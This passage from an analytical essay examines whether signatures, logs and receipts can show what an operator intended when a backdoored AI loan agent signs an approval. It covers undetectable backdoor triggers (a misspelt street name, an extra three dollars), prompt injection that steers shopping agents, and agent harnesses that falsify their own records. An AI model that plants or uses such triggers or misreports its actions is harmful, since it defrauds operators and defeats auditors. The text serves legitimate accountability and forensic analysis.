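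This would help with a virus that signs letters by itself, but not with the disputed loan. The bank's signing program could work flawlessly, accepting letters only from the agent and signing exactly what it receives, and it would still have signed the loan letter. The fault, if there is one, is in the model, which has no readable source code for the evaluators to examine.

In another respect, the bank has a weaker excuse than the people Ellison and Schneier worried about, because it deliberately gave its agent permission to use the key. The owner of an infected home computer may not have known that the computer could sign documents unprompted.

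### The argument from tampering

The bank could develop the older critique into an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A signature binds a party because only that party controls the key.
2. In an automated system, software uses the key when a model's output tells it to.
3. A backdoor lets an outsider choose the model's output without touching the key.
4. Inspection cannot, in general, exclude a backdoor.
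5. So a valid signature does not show that the party, or any policy it adopted, chose the act.

Recent research on AI agents supports much of this. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that current methods authenticate only the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, and not the weights that produce its behaviour, the instructions that limit its task, or the intent behind its next action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes holding a credential from having authority for a particular action. An agent with a valid credential can still do something that nobody with the right to decide had delegated to it.

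Surapani and colleagues compare prompt injection to an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them for someone who has no right to them. The comparison also fits backdoors. The agent can sign letters for the bank, and the trigger makes it do so for an attacker who has no right to sign them.

### When a rule binds the bank anyway

The first premise gives only one reason why a signature might bind someone. A contract or statute can also bind the owner of a key regardless of who used it. The bank could promise customers in its terms that it will honour any signed approval, and some laws attribute an automated system's messages to the party it was programmed for. Under such a rule, the borrower does not need to prove that the bank chose to make the loan.

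*How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on a similar arrangement. It discusses legal entities called A-corps, whose actions are all signed with a key or token. Investigators could trace a signature back through a chain of delegation to the A-corp and the human behind it. The paper concludes that outsiders can verify, just by checking the signature, that an action such as a wire transfer was authorised.

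This works if "authorised" means that someone used a key for which the A-corp has agreed to answer, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to know whom to sue. If the word means that the human wanted the transfer, the signature and chain don't prove it, because a backdoored agent would produce the same ones.

A rule of this kind can also be too harsh. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 created a presumption that the person named in a certificate intended to be bound by the signed document. Critics objected that many computer users couldn't tell whether their system was working properly. Slaw illustrates their fear with the hypothetical case of a grandmother who loses her house because she chose a weak password. Utah later repealed the act. A bank that automates its lending is in a better position than an individual user like her to understand the risk and insure against it.

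The objection therefore limits what the bank can do with the argument. Even if the bank is right that the signature doesn't show it chose the loan, a rule may still require it to honour the loan. That rule wouldn't make the signature evidence of what the bank wanted.

### When a person approves each loan

The bank could have an employee approve every loan before the agent signs. The second premise, that the key is used on the model's output alone, would then no longer hold. But the employee can judge only what the system displays.

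Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, discusses an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the only evidence of approval is a confirmation logged by the agent's own chat interface. This shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation under an employee's account. Much better evidence would be a permission that a separate server issued before the email was sent, naming the recipient and including a hash of the attachment. Zhao writes that even this doesn't show what the person understood.

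The bank could prevent Ellison and Schneier's document swap by having a separate signing program display the letter from the exact data it is about to sign. The employee would then know that the bank was lending this borrower 40,000 dollars. But a poisoned template could make the agent falsely report that it had verified the borrower's income, and the employee might have agreed only because of that report. The bank would still have chosen to make the loan, so its complaint would be about fraud or a mistake of fact, which are familiar grounds for contesting paper contracts.

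Human approval also becomes less meaningful as the number of loans grows. Zhao warns that asking for approval of every action may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Zhao also notes that one approval can cover a clearly defined batch. An employee who approves a batch has consented to a type of loan and may never have looked at the one in dispute.

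### The trigger has to come from somewhere

An outsider who uses a backdoor may never handle the key, but usually has to get a trigger into the model's inputs. If the bank records those inputs, its records will contain the trigger.

In the loan example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the dishonest trainer sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers how to change a few bits of their application so that the model will approve it. For example, a customer might change the least significant bits of the requested amount by asking for 40,003 dollars instead of 40,000.

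A reader of that application would have little reason to suspect the extra three dollars. If the bank has kept only a summary that rounds the amount to the nearest hundred, it has destroyed what may be the best evidence for its claim.

Copies of the applications aren't always enough. A backdoor could respond to the date, a note in the agent's memory, or the way the bank compressed the model, and a malicious template can act on every reply. The bank would therefore need to record everything the model read, including text the template added, as well as the date and the exact version of the system.

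These records let the bank look for evidence of an outsider instead of only pointing out that one might exist. They don't refute the third premise, because an outsider may still have chosen the model's output.

### A possibility is not yet evidence

The fourth premise is true in general, since cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes its findings as "decisive negative results" for current forms of accountability when one party trains a model for another. These results concern whether a customer can check the trainer's work, not whether a backdoor caused a particular approval.

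A bank that blames a bad loan on a backdoor has to compare that explanation with others. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a loan model that mistakenly approves 20 hopeless applicants a year, and an attacker uses a backdoor in one of these models 20 times a year. Together the banks will make 20,000 bad loans by mistake and 20 because of the backdoor. A bank that knows only that it made a bad loan should consider an ordinary mistake 1,000 times more likely than a backdoor. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a bank that wants a court to believe in a backdoor needs some reason to think its own case is unusual.

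The disputed application might contain evidence that it used the backdoor. Suppose a particular misspelt street name appears in one in 10,000 honest applications but in every application that uses the backdoor. Finding that name in the disputed application multiplies the odds that it used the backdoor by 10,000, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 10 to 1 in favour.

But this calculation assumes that the investigator had a reason beforehand to look for that misspelling. Most applications contain something unusual. An investigator who would have accepted any of 500 equally rare oddities would find at least one in about 5% of honest applications, if the oddities are independent. Finding one then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only about 20, which leaves the chance of one at roughly 2%. Running the application again without the oddity would be a much better test.

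The fourth premise may also hurt the bank. The stronger the bank's evidence that backdoors can be undetectable, the harder it is for the bank to say it couldn't have foreseen one when it connected the model to its signing key.

### Three denials that sound the same

A bank that blames a backdoor may truthfully be a victim of tampering, or it may be making an excuse for its own wrongdoing. An outsider may also have activated the backdoor to make the bank look guilty.

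| The bank's position | What happened | Is the denial true? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | An engineer at the startup planted a backdoor and sold the trigger to the borrower | Yes |
| Culprit | The bank wanted the loan at the time and now regrets it | No |
| Framed | A rival used a backdoor to make the agent approve a loan to a criminal, then published the letter | Yes |

In all three cases, an outsider sees a validly signed letter that the bank says it never meant to send. The engineer and the borrower hope that nobody will notice the loan, while the rival needs people to see the letter and believe it. The rival's goal is therefore a signature that the bank can't deny. But publishing the letter doesn't prove a frame-up, because an honest whistleblower would also publish a letter that exposed real wrongdoing.

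Zhao's proof explains why the signature can't settle such a case. Suppose a claim is true in one possible world and false in another, but an auditor would find the same records in both. Any rule for reading the records must give the same verdict in both worlds, so "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them. A rule that never makes a mistake must therefore answer "undecidable". The proof is about whether an agent's actions followed a stated policy, but the reasoning also applies to the bank's denial if the only record is a signed letter.

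An auditor can stop there, but a court has to decide who bears the loss. In a civil case, it usually asks which version of events is more probable, and that depends partly on how often other banks lie.

Let *v* be the share of disputed approvals that a backdoor really caused, and let *c* be the share of the remaining cases in which the bank falsely blames one. If every victim speaks up, the share of these denials that are true is

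*v* / (*v* + *c*(1 − *v*))

Suppose *v* is 5%.

| Banks without an excuse that blame a backdoor | Denials that are true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 72% |

A court that knew only these percentages would reject every denial in the first two cases, including true ones, and accept every denial in the last, including false ones. Because it is hard to prove that a model has no backdoor, culprits can easily blame one, which makes victims less believable when they truthfully do the same. Anything that makes false denials riskier, such as records that might expose them, therefore helps victims.

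Finding a real backdoor doesn't always clear the bank. The head of lending, with the bank's full agreement, might have asked the startup to plant one to get friends' loans approved, then pretended to discover it only when a reviewer became suspicious. An investigator would find a working backdoor in the model and its trigger in the application, and could explain exactly how the loan was approved, but the bank would still be lying if it denied authorizing the approval.

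### How far the argument goes

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what it means for a signature to "show" something. If "show" means "prove", the argument succeeds, because a valid signature is compatible with an approval that the bank never chose and that none of its policies allowed.

If non-repudiation means evidence, the argument goes too far. Suppose the agent has signed 54,000 letters and all but 100 followed the bank's lending policy. Someone who picks a letter at random and verifies its signature can be 99.8% confident that the letter reflects what the bank wanted. But disputes will mostly be about the 100 letters that didn't follow the policy. If an approval clearly broke the policy, the signature is very little evidence that the bank wanted it.

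The argument so far also doesn't depend on a backdoor, because the software will sign the mistakes of a model that hasn't been tampered with. *AI Identity* mentions invented tool calls and changes in behaviour between versions as ways a properly authenticated agent can exceed its mandate. Once software signs whatever a model outputs, the signature may not reflect the bank's intentions. A backdoor differs from a mistake in that an outsider may have chosen the act.

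None of this prevents the borrower from proving what the agent did. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define non-repudiation for agents without reference to anyone's intentions. With a suitable record, no party, including the operator, could deny that an action took place or dispute which agent performed it, its inputs and outputs, or its place in the sequence. For the loan, such a record could establish that the agent read this application and then issued this letter. The record would be just as true if someone had tampered with the model, provided they hadn't also altered the record.

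The argument does show that we can't infer what an operator wanted from what the system did. Surapani and colleagues distinguish key-holder non-repudiation, which they consider achievable, from intent non-repudiation, which they regard as an open problem that more cryptography can't solve. The bank could also sign its weights, its logs and its employees' approvals, but each signature would show only that someone or something had used a key.

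The borrower can still easily prove that people at the bank connected the agent to the signing key and let it approve small loans. A backdoor in the loan model can't explain that decision. The borrower can also show that the agent sent this letter. Whether that is enough to make the bank pay, without proof that it wanted this particular loan, is a legal question.

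## Logs and signed receipts for what an automated system did

The borrower can prove that the bank's key signed the loan letter. The two sides will also argue about what the agent read, which model it ran and whether anyone has changed the records since. They can use a log to settle some of these questions, depending on who wrote it and who else holds a copy.

### Chaining entries together

A hash-chained log gives each entry a link that depends on every entry before it. If *e*ⱼ is entry *j* and H is a hash function, the entry's link is

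ℓⱼ = H(*e*ⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁)

where ‖ joins two pieces of data and ℓ₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log of the disputed loan has four entries, and someone at the bank later changes the credit score in entry 2. The links below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original link | Link after the score becomes 720 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens the application | 9b41 | 9b41 |
| 2. Credit check returns a score of 480 | 3fd0 | a816 |
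| 3. Model approves 40,000 dollars | c27a | 04bd |
| 4. Agent signs the letter | 58e6 | e39f |

If the bank leaves the old links in place, anyone who recomputes them will find a mismatch at entry 2. The bank could avoid this by replacing all the later links too, but the log would then end in e39f instead of 58e6. Another party who had kept 58e6 as a checkpoint would know that the log had changed.

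Cutting off the end of the log is easier. If the bank deletes entry 4, the first three entries still verify, and only someone with the later checkpoint can tell that the fourth is missing. A checkpoint doesn't reveal an action that was never logged. If the agent also read a note from its memory and the software didn't record this, the chain is still valid.

The bank could distribute checkpoints with little extra effort by printing the latest link in every letter it signs. Each borrower would then hold evidence of what the log contained up to that point.

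### A definition of agent non-repudiation

In Keita and Homan's formal definition, a rule fixed in advance selects which actions the log must cover, such as tool calls or messages. Each selected action must have an entry that binds together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and the action's position in the session. If the agent or its operator later denies or alters any of these, a verifier will reject the log and locate the altered entry.

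The log must also be complete, meaning no selected action can take effect before its entry exists. Telling an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause it to skip an entry. Keita and Homan's tool, K-Veritas, records each action at the point where the agent calls its tools. An outside server, which receives only hashes, signs the start of the chain and its last link.

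If the rule covers signing letters but not reading from memory, the bank could have a log that proves the agent sent the letter but omits the note that triggered it.

Keita and Homan, who write mainly about scientific experiments, acknowledge that several attacks remain possible. Someone who controls the operating system or firmware can feed the recorder false information, and anyone who steals the server's signing key can sign anything. The tool also doesn't record runs that take place outside it. These weaknesses would apply to agents too, and the bank's own administrators control the machines its agent runs on.

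### Which claims the records can settle

Even a good log may not answer the question in dispute. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only if someone has specified, before any verdict, the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. There are three possible verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one followed the policy.
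- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one relevant action broke the policy.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

Zhao gives the example of a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails sent in March with attachments. For each one, a person must have approved a permission beforehand that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a separate log.

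| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable, since a configuration doesn't record any emails |
| B | All three logs agree about one email | This email followed the policy |
| C | The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission | Claim contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no permission, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
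| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies but lists three emails, while the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state E, either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth email, so the auditor can't count it as a violation.

Zhao proves that an auditor can't support a claim that an automated system committed no violations unless three conditions hold. Independent evidence must rule out unrecorded violations. Each approval must be tied to the details of the action, such as the recipient and attachment. And the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity, because signatures and hash chains protect only entries that were recorded.

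Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. If the bank said that its agent never lends outside its policy, the disputed loan alone would contradict it. A claim that nobody tampered with the agent in March would be far harder to support, because an attacker may have left no record.

### Who writes the record

An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness alone wrote the record in every one. When they added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its record by omitting a reply from the model or inventing a sentence, the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

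Records can also be wrong without malice. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected some of the model's replies without logging the replies or the rejections.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. One AI model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

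Dai and colleagues had much better results with a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. It exposed all 28 falsified records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When a harness logged a false test result and also gave it to the model, the ledger contained the false result too, but a log of the processes run on the machine exposed it in all 11 cases.

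An operator could also falsify the ledger. In the experiment, the company hosting the model had its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. The bank runs its model itself, so no outside company has such copies. The bank would need another party to keep the ledger, or at least regular checkpoints of it.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can record actions and block them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that intercepts each action, decides whether to allow, change, postpone or refuse it, and issues a receipt for the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. At the bank, a gateway could refuse to sign any approval for an applicant below a certain credit score, whatever the model's output. If the gateway authenticates its records with a shared secret key, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes, the records are no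 use to a judge who distrusts the bank.

Signing can also take place in protected hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that holds the keys where the agent can't copy them. The program signs only actions within a mandate, a statement of limits that a named person has signed. It also keeps a hash-chained log of what it signs or refuses, and sends the latest link as a checkpoint to every service the agent contacts. Ganesan has not built the full system and acknowledges that someone with administrator access could defeat its check on which program is requesting a signature.

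*InterSAGE* (2026) similarly keeps an agent's key in the kernel, the trusted core of the system, and argues that the agent can then deny a recorded action only by claiming that the kernel was compromised. This is reasonable as a claim about what the agent did, but an attacker who backdoors a loan model doesn't need to compromise the kernel, because the model makes the agent request a signature in the usual way.

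The service that receives an agent's request is better placed to contradict a dishonest operator. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle.

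If the bank's agent reported that it had verified the borrower's income with an outside service, a receipt from that service could confirm it. Not finding a receipt would be weaker evidence, because a search of the public log may not return every match. Services can also collude with an operator, and an action that involves no service leaves no receipt. Figuera reported zero adoption in May 2026. The design uses a form of EdDSA, which is now on the NSA's phase-out list.

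### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records both what a customer allowed and what the agent bought. Work to standardise it now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorise a purchase. A customer who is present sees the final purchase on a trusted screen and signs it. A customer who will be absent signs a set of limits in advance, such as a maximum price, together with the agent's public key. The agent later signs a specific purchase, and the merchant checks it against the limits.

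The merchant signs the offer, and the receipts contain hashes of the mandates, so someone investigating a dispute can check that the documents belong together. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is also developing a way to share what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

The promise of "non-repudiable proof of intent" in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is too strong when an agent chooses the purchase. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added one factual claim about stock or a product's lineage to a product description. In 73.3% of trials on one Google model, the agent then chose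 a more expensive item, and the purchase still passed every check. The attack worked on all 17 Google models they tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) likewise concludes that signed mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain but don't show that the purchase matched the person's request.

A mandate could still be useful to the bank. Suppose the bank had signed one that allowed loans of up to $50,000 to applicants with a credit score of at least 600. The borrower in the disputed loan had a score of 480, so the mandate would show that the bank had not authorised the loan, and a program that enforced it would have blocked the letter. If the score had been 650, the bank would have authorised the loan in advance, even if a backdoor caused the approval.

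Surapani and colleagues write that showing a signature reflects a person's intent requires either human approval or a formal demonstration that the action falls within the original instruction. Numerical limits make such a demonstration practical, but only if someone sets them and the figures are accurate. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, which asks the customer to confirm each purchase, set no limits.

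| Source of the record | What it could prove about the loan | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own harness | What the bank's software wrote down | Whether the record is true and complete |
| A gateway run by the bank | What the agent requested and which rule allowed it, if the bank is honest | Whether the bank forged or changed the record |
| A hardware-bound signer | That the agent requested this signature under a named employee's mandate | Why the model approved the loan |
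| The receiver of an action | That a payment service received the order to pay | What the agent did without contacting that service |
| A signed mandate | Which limits the bank set beforehand | Whether the bank wanted every loan within them |

### What to keep for a later test

None of these records explains why the model approved the loan. To test a claim of tampering, an expert has to run the same system again, which is possible only if the bank has kept the following:

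- The model's weights, adapters, tokenizer and chat template, with a hash of each.
- The settings, including the software versions, any compression, the way the model picked words and the random seed.
- The definitions of the tools, as the agent saw them, and the replies that the tools returned.
- The complete text that the model read, including notes from memory and anything the template added, with the date and time.

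Zhao adds the versions of any controls on the agent, such as an approval step. Without those versions, the expert couldn't tell whether the bank had switched off a safeguard.

Figuera's receipts contain only hashes of the inputs and outputs, and nobody can recreate a file from its hash, so the bank would have to keep the full text separately. AP2 leaves rules for retaining and retrieving evidence outside its specification, although *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) includes retention as a phase of the protocol's life cycle.

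The bank should also give the hashes to another party before any dispute, to rule out a backdoor that it planted afterwards. Sharing the hashes needn't reveal anyone's application. An outsider might guess a short, predictable record and check the guess against the hash, but the bank can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

The text takes little storage space. If the agent handles 1,000 applications a day and each needs 50 kilobytes, a year's records take up about 18 gigabytes. The weights are larger, but the bank needs only one copy of each version.

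### Replaying the decision

Before the replay, a neutral expert checks the files against the hashes that the other party holds. The expert then gives the model the recorded input, sets the clock to the original date and supplies the recorded tool replies instead of live ones. Keita and Homan note that an agent's outputs aren't exactly repeatable, so a single rejection proves little. The expert should run the application many times and compare approval rates.

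Suppose the model approves the disputed application in 190 of 200 runs. The expert can then look for the cause by changing only details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as spelling and punctuation. If there are 64 such details, the expert replaces half of them with neutral versions and checks whether the approvals stop. This shows which half contains the trigger, and repeating the process finds a single responsible detail in six rounds. If correcting one misspelt street name cuts the approvals to 3 in 200, the misspelling is probably the trigger.

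This search can fail if the trigger has two parts that end up in different halves, because changing either half stops the approvals. The expert would then have to change smaller groups of details. The search also can't find a trigger that the bank never recorded.

Finding a detail that flips the result does not prove that someone tampered with the model. Trivial changes to some inputs also reverse the answers of ordinary models, and Louck and colleagues changed the choices of untampered models with one sentence. A better test is to add the misspelling to 100 other very weak applications. If approvals rise from 2 to 95, and other misspellings don't have this effect, the model has evidently learned a general rule about that street name.

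The rule could still be a shortcut that the model learned from honest data. To check, the expert can search the training data for the misspelling and repeat the test on earlier checkpoints. If the effect is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, it appeared during the training between them.

This test would miss a backdoor activated by a digital signature, since the signature wouldn't work in any other application. The model would only look unusually sensitive to small changes, and the expert would have to find the signature check in the model itself.

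Suppose the replay succeeds, and other evidence shows that an engineer at the startup planted the misspelling as a trigger. The bank's log is still accurate, even though nobody at the bank authorised what the agent did. The agent did read the application, approve the loan and sign the letter, in that order.

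## Who answers for the acts of a tampered system

A log can show that an agent approved a loan, and a replay can show that a misspelt street name caused the approval, but someone still has to bear the loss. The engineer who planted the backdoor is not accountable if nobody can identify them, or if they have left the country with the money.

### Five candidates

Several parties might have to answer for the disputed loan, and one of them answering doesn't excuse the others.

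| Party | Evidence against it | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever planted the backdoor | Access records, upload histories, the source of the poisoned examples | Someone else may have used the account |
| Whoever triggered it | The trigger in the application, payments or messages about it | An honest applicant can make the same spelling mistake |
| The developer (the startup) | A backdoor in the file as the startup delivered it | It may have come with the public model |
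| The hosting site | A warning that the site received and ignored | The warning may have been too vague to act on |
| The operator (the bank) | The agent's permissions, missing checks, ignored alarms | No check might have found the backdoor |

Upload histories are often the easiest of these records to get. Düzgün used them to trace the five malicious models on Hugging Face to two accounts, but an account doesn't show who used it. In the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks, the release records pointed to maintainers who had done nothing wrong.

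Access records become more useful once an investigator knows how someone planted the backdoor. Suppose the bank's backdoor is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, saved a week later. Forty people at the startup could change the data, the training program or the weights at some point that year, but only six had access during that week. If someone edited the weights directly, that person is probably one of the six. If someone poisoned the data, they could have done it months before the model trained on it, so all forty are still suspects.

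To trace poisoned data, the investigator needs a record of who supplied or labelled each example. If one annotator handled 5% of the loan records, about 2.5 of 50 poisoned examples would be expected to pass through that annotator's account by chance. Finding 48 there would be strong evidence that the account was involved. The misspelling might still have been in the applications before the annotator received them, so the record has to cover the earlier steps too.

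Since an innocent person can trigger a backdoor, the bank would need evidence that the borrower knew about it, such as a payment to the engineer. A rejected earlier application, identical except for the correct spelling, would also be suspicious.

Hosting sites are usually the hardest to hold responsible. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content, as long as it removes the content promptly after finding out. Hugging Face disabled the five malicious repositories within three days of the scan.

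### What a backdoor's key identifies

A non-replicable backdoor seems to offer better evidence, because nobody can activate it on a new input without the secret key. If the disputed application contains a valid activation and isn't a copy of an earlier one, someone with the key must have prepared it.

The person who activates the backdoor need not be the planter or the borrower. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the malicious trainer's friends may also hold the key, and a customer of the trainer's "profile-cleaning" service can activate the backdoor without ever having the key. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that a trainer could sell access to the hidden control.

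Keys can also be stolen. A planter could even publish the key after using it, so that anyone could have prepared the later activations. Few people could have prepared an activation that predates the leak, but a later one provides almost no evidence of who was responsible.

An engineer accused on the evidence of a key can argue, much as the bank does, that the key was used but the accused didn't choose the act. The bank can't consistently treat its own signature as weak evidence and the engineer's key as conclusive. An important difference is that banks have to hold signing keys, while hardly anyone has an innocent reason to hold the key to a backdoor in a bank's loan model. Finding that key on the engineer's laptop would be serious evidence, unless someone had put it there to frame the engineer.

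### "The computer did it"

Courts have heard similar denials before. The two best-known British examples went in opposite directions, and neither involved machine learning.

In *R v Caffrey* (2003), a jury tried 19-year-old Aaron Caffrey over an attack that had crippled the Port of Houston's web systems two years earlier. Both sides agreed that the attack came from his home computer, according to The Register (2003). The prosecution said he had been aiming at another chat-room user and hit the port by mistake. Caffrey said hackers had taken control of the machine with a Trojan, a malicious program that installs itself without the owner's knowledge. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* reports that he also blamed the hackers for planting the evidence.

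Investigators found attack tools on the computer but no Trojan. Caffrey said the Trojan had deleted itself, but the prosecution denied that such technology existed, according to SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004). The jury acquitted him after three hours.

The verdict doesn't show that there was a Trojan, because reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal in a criminal trial. A bank that disowns a loan is normally in a civil court, where the mere possibility of tampering carries much less weight. The bank also controls its own machines and could have kept better records than a teenager at home. But the bank's opponent could no longer argue that undetectable backdoors are impossible in principle.

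The denial is much stronger when someone finds the malicious program. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan horse defence results in child porn acquittal* describes the case of Karl Schofield, whom police had arrested over 14 illegal images. A defence expert proved that Schofield's computer had a Trojan, and prosecutors accepted that the Trojan had probably downloaded the images.

In the Post Office cases, courts trusted computer records. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office prosecuted many of them. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of them in 2024.

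Horizon had bugs, and in 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) records a peer saying that Fujitsu had an office that altered sub-postmasters' balances. A shortfall in Horizon was therefore poor evidence that the sub-postmaster had taken money.

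The sub-postmasters couldn't easily show this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* quotes a description of an "improper burden" that defendants could not discharge. Each conviction made Horizon look more reliable at the next trial. Lawyers for one defendant, Seema Misra, asked several times for more information about the system.

Caffrey was acquitted without having to show that there was a Trojan on his computer, while sub-postmasters went to prison because they couldn't identify a bug in the Post Office's software. Always believing defendants who blame the computer would let culprits go free, but never believing them would punish victims of faults and tampering. The Post Office cases also show that the outcome can depend heavily on who holds the records.

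### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before using its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the older presumption returned.

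Reform has been slow. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026, peers proposed restoring section 69, and Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the argument that a lone defendant can't examine how a corporation's system works.

A revised amendment followed in March. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it on 10 March. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Arbuthnot had told the House the minister seemed determined to address the problem through court rules instead. He also cited a letter from the minister about stricter practice abroad. France requires proof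 that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on its output.

The court rules seem likely to change less than the amendment would have. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules on some kinds of computer evidence, for ministers to discuss with the peers. Members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging compliance with existing conditions, which would leave the presumption in place. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not amend the part on hearsay that the draft concerned, so the presumption appears to be still in force in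 December 2026.

The committee's worry is reasonable, since so many prosecutions rely on computer records. But Baroness Kidron, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without access to the system. *Resolving disputes through computer evidence*, a post on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze, argues that the operator should have to prove that its system worked. It adds that most systems can't produce such proof, so a new rule would also require better records.

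In the disputed loan, the presumption would work against the bank, because the bank is claiming that its computer went wrong. This is fairer than in the Post Office cases, since the bank has the model and the logs. However, it is unclear what "working correctly" means for a tampered model, because the bank's machines may have multiplied the weights without error and still done something the bank never authorised.

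### Rules that don't ask what anyone meant

Contract law can assign an automated act to someone without examining anyone's intentions. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of the programs' actions or the resulting terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool of the person who uses it.

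This defeats the argument that the loan is invalid because no employee saw it, but it doesn't quite settle the argument about tampering. The Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents only when the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. The bank could argue that a tool under someone else's secret control was no longer its tool. The borrower could reply that the bank chose the agent, connected it to the key and left it running. Neither Act mentions tampered models, but the borrower's argument fits the commentary better.

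The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), drafted by the UN's commission on trade law, lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The model law is binding only in countries that adopt it.

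Under that exception, two borrowers with identical letters would be treated differently. One made an innocent spelling mistake and believed the approval, and so could hold the bank to it. The other could not, having paid an engineer for the misspelling and known that the bank didn't expect to approve the loan. The court would have to determine what the borrower knew, but would not have to attribute any intention to the bank's model.

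Product liability deals with harm instead of contracts. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Three of its provisions matter for tampering:

- Cybersecurity: courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective.
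- Disclosure: a claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Third parties: a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person because someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

If a hacker exploits a security defect in a heating controller and starts a house fire, the manufacturer owes the owner full compensation and can then try to recover the money from the hacker.

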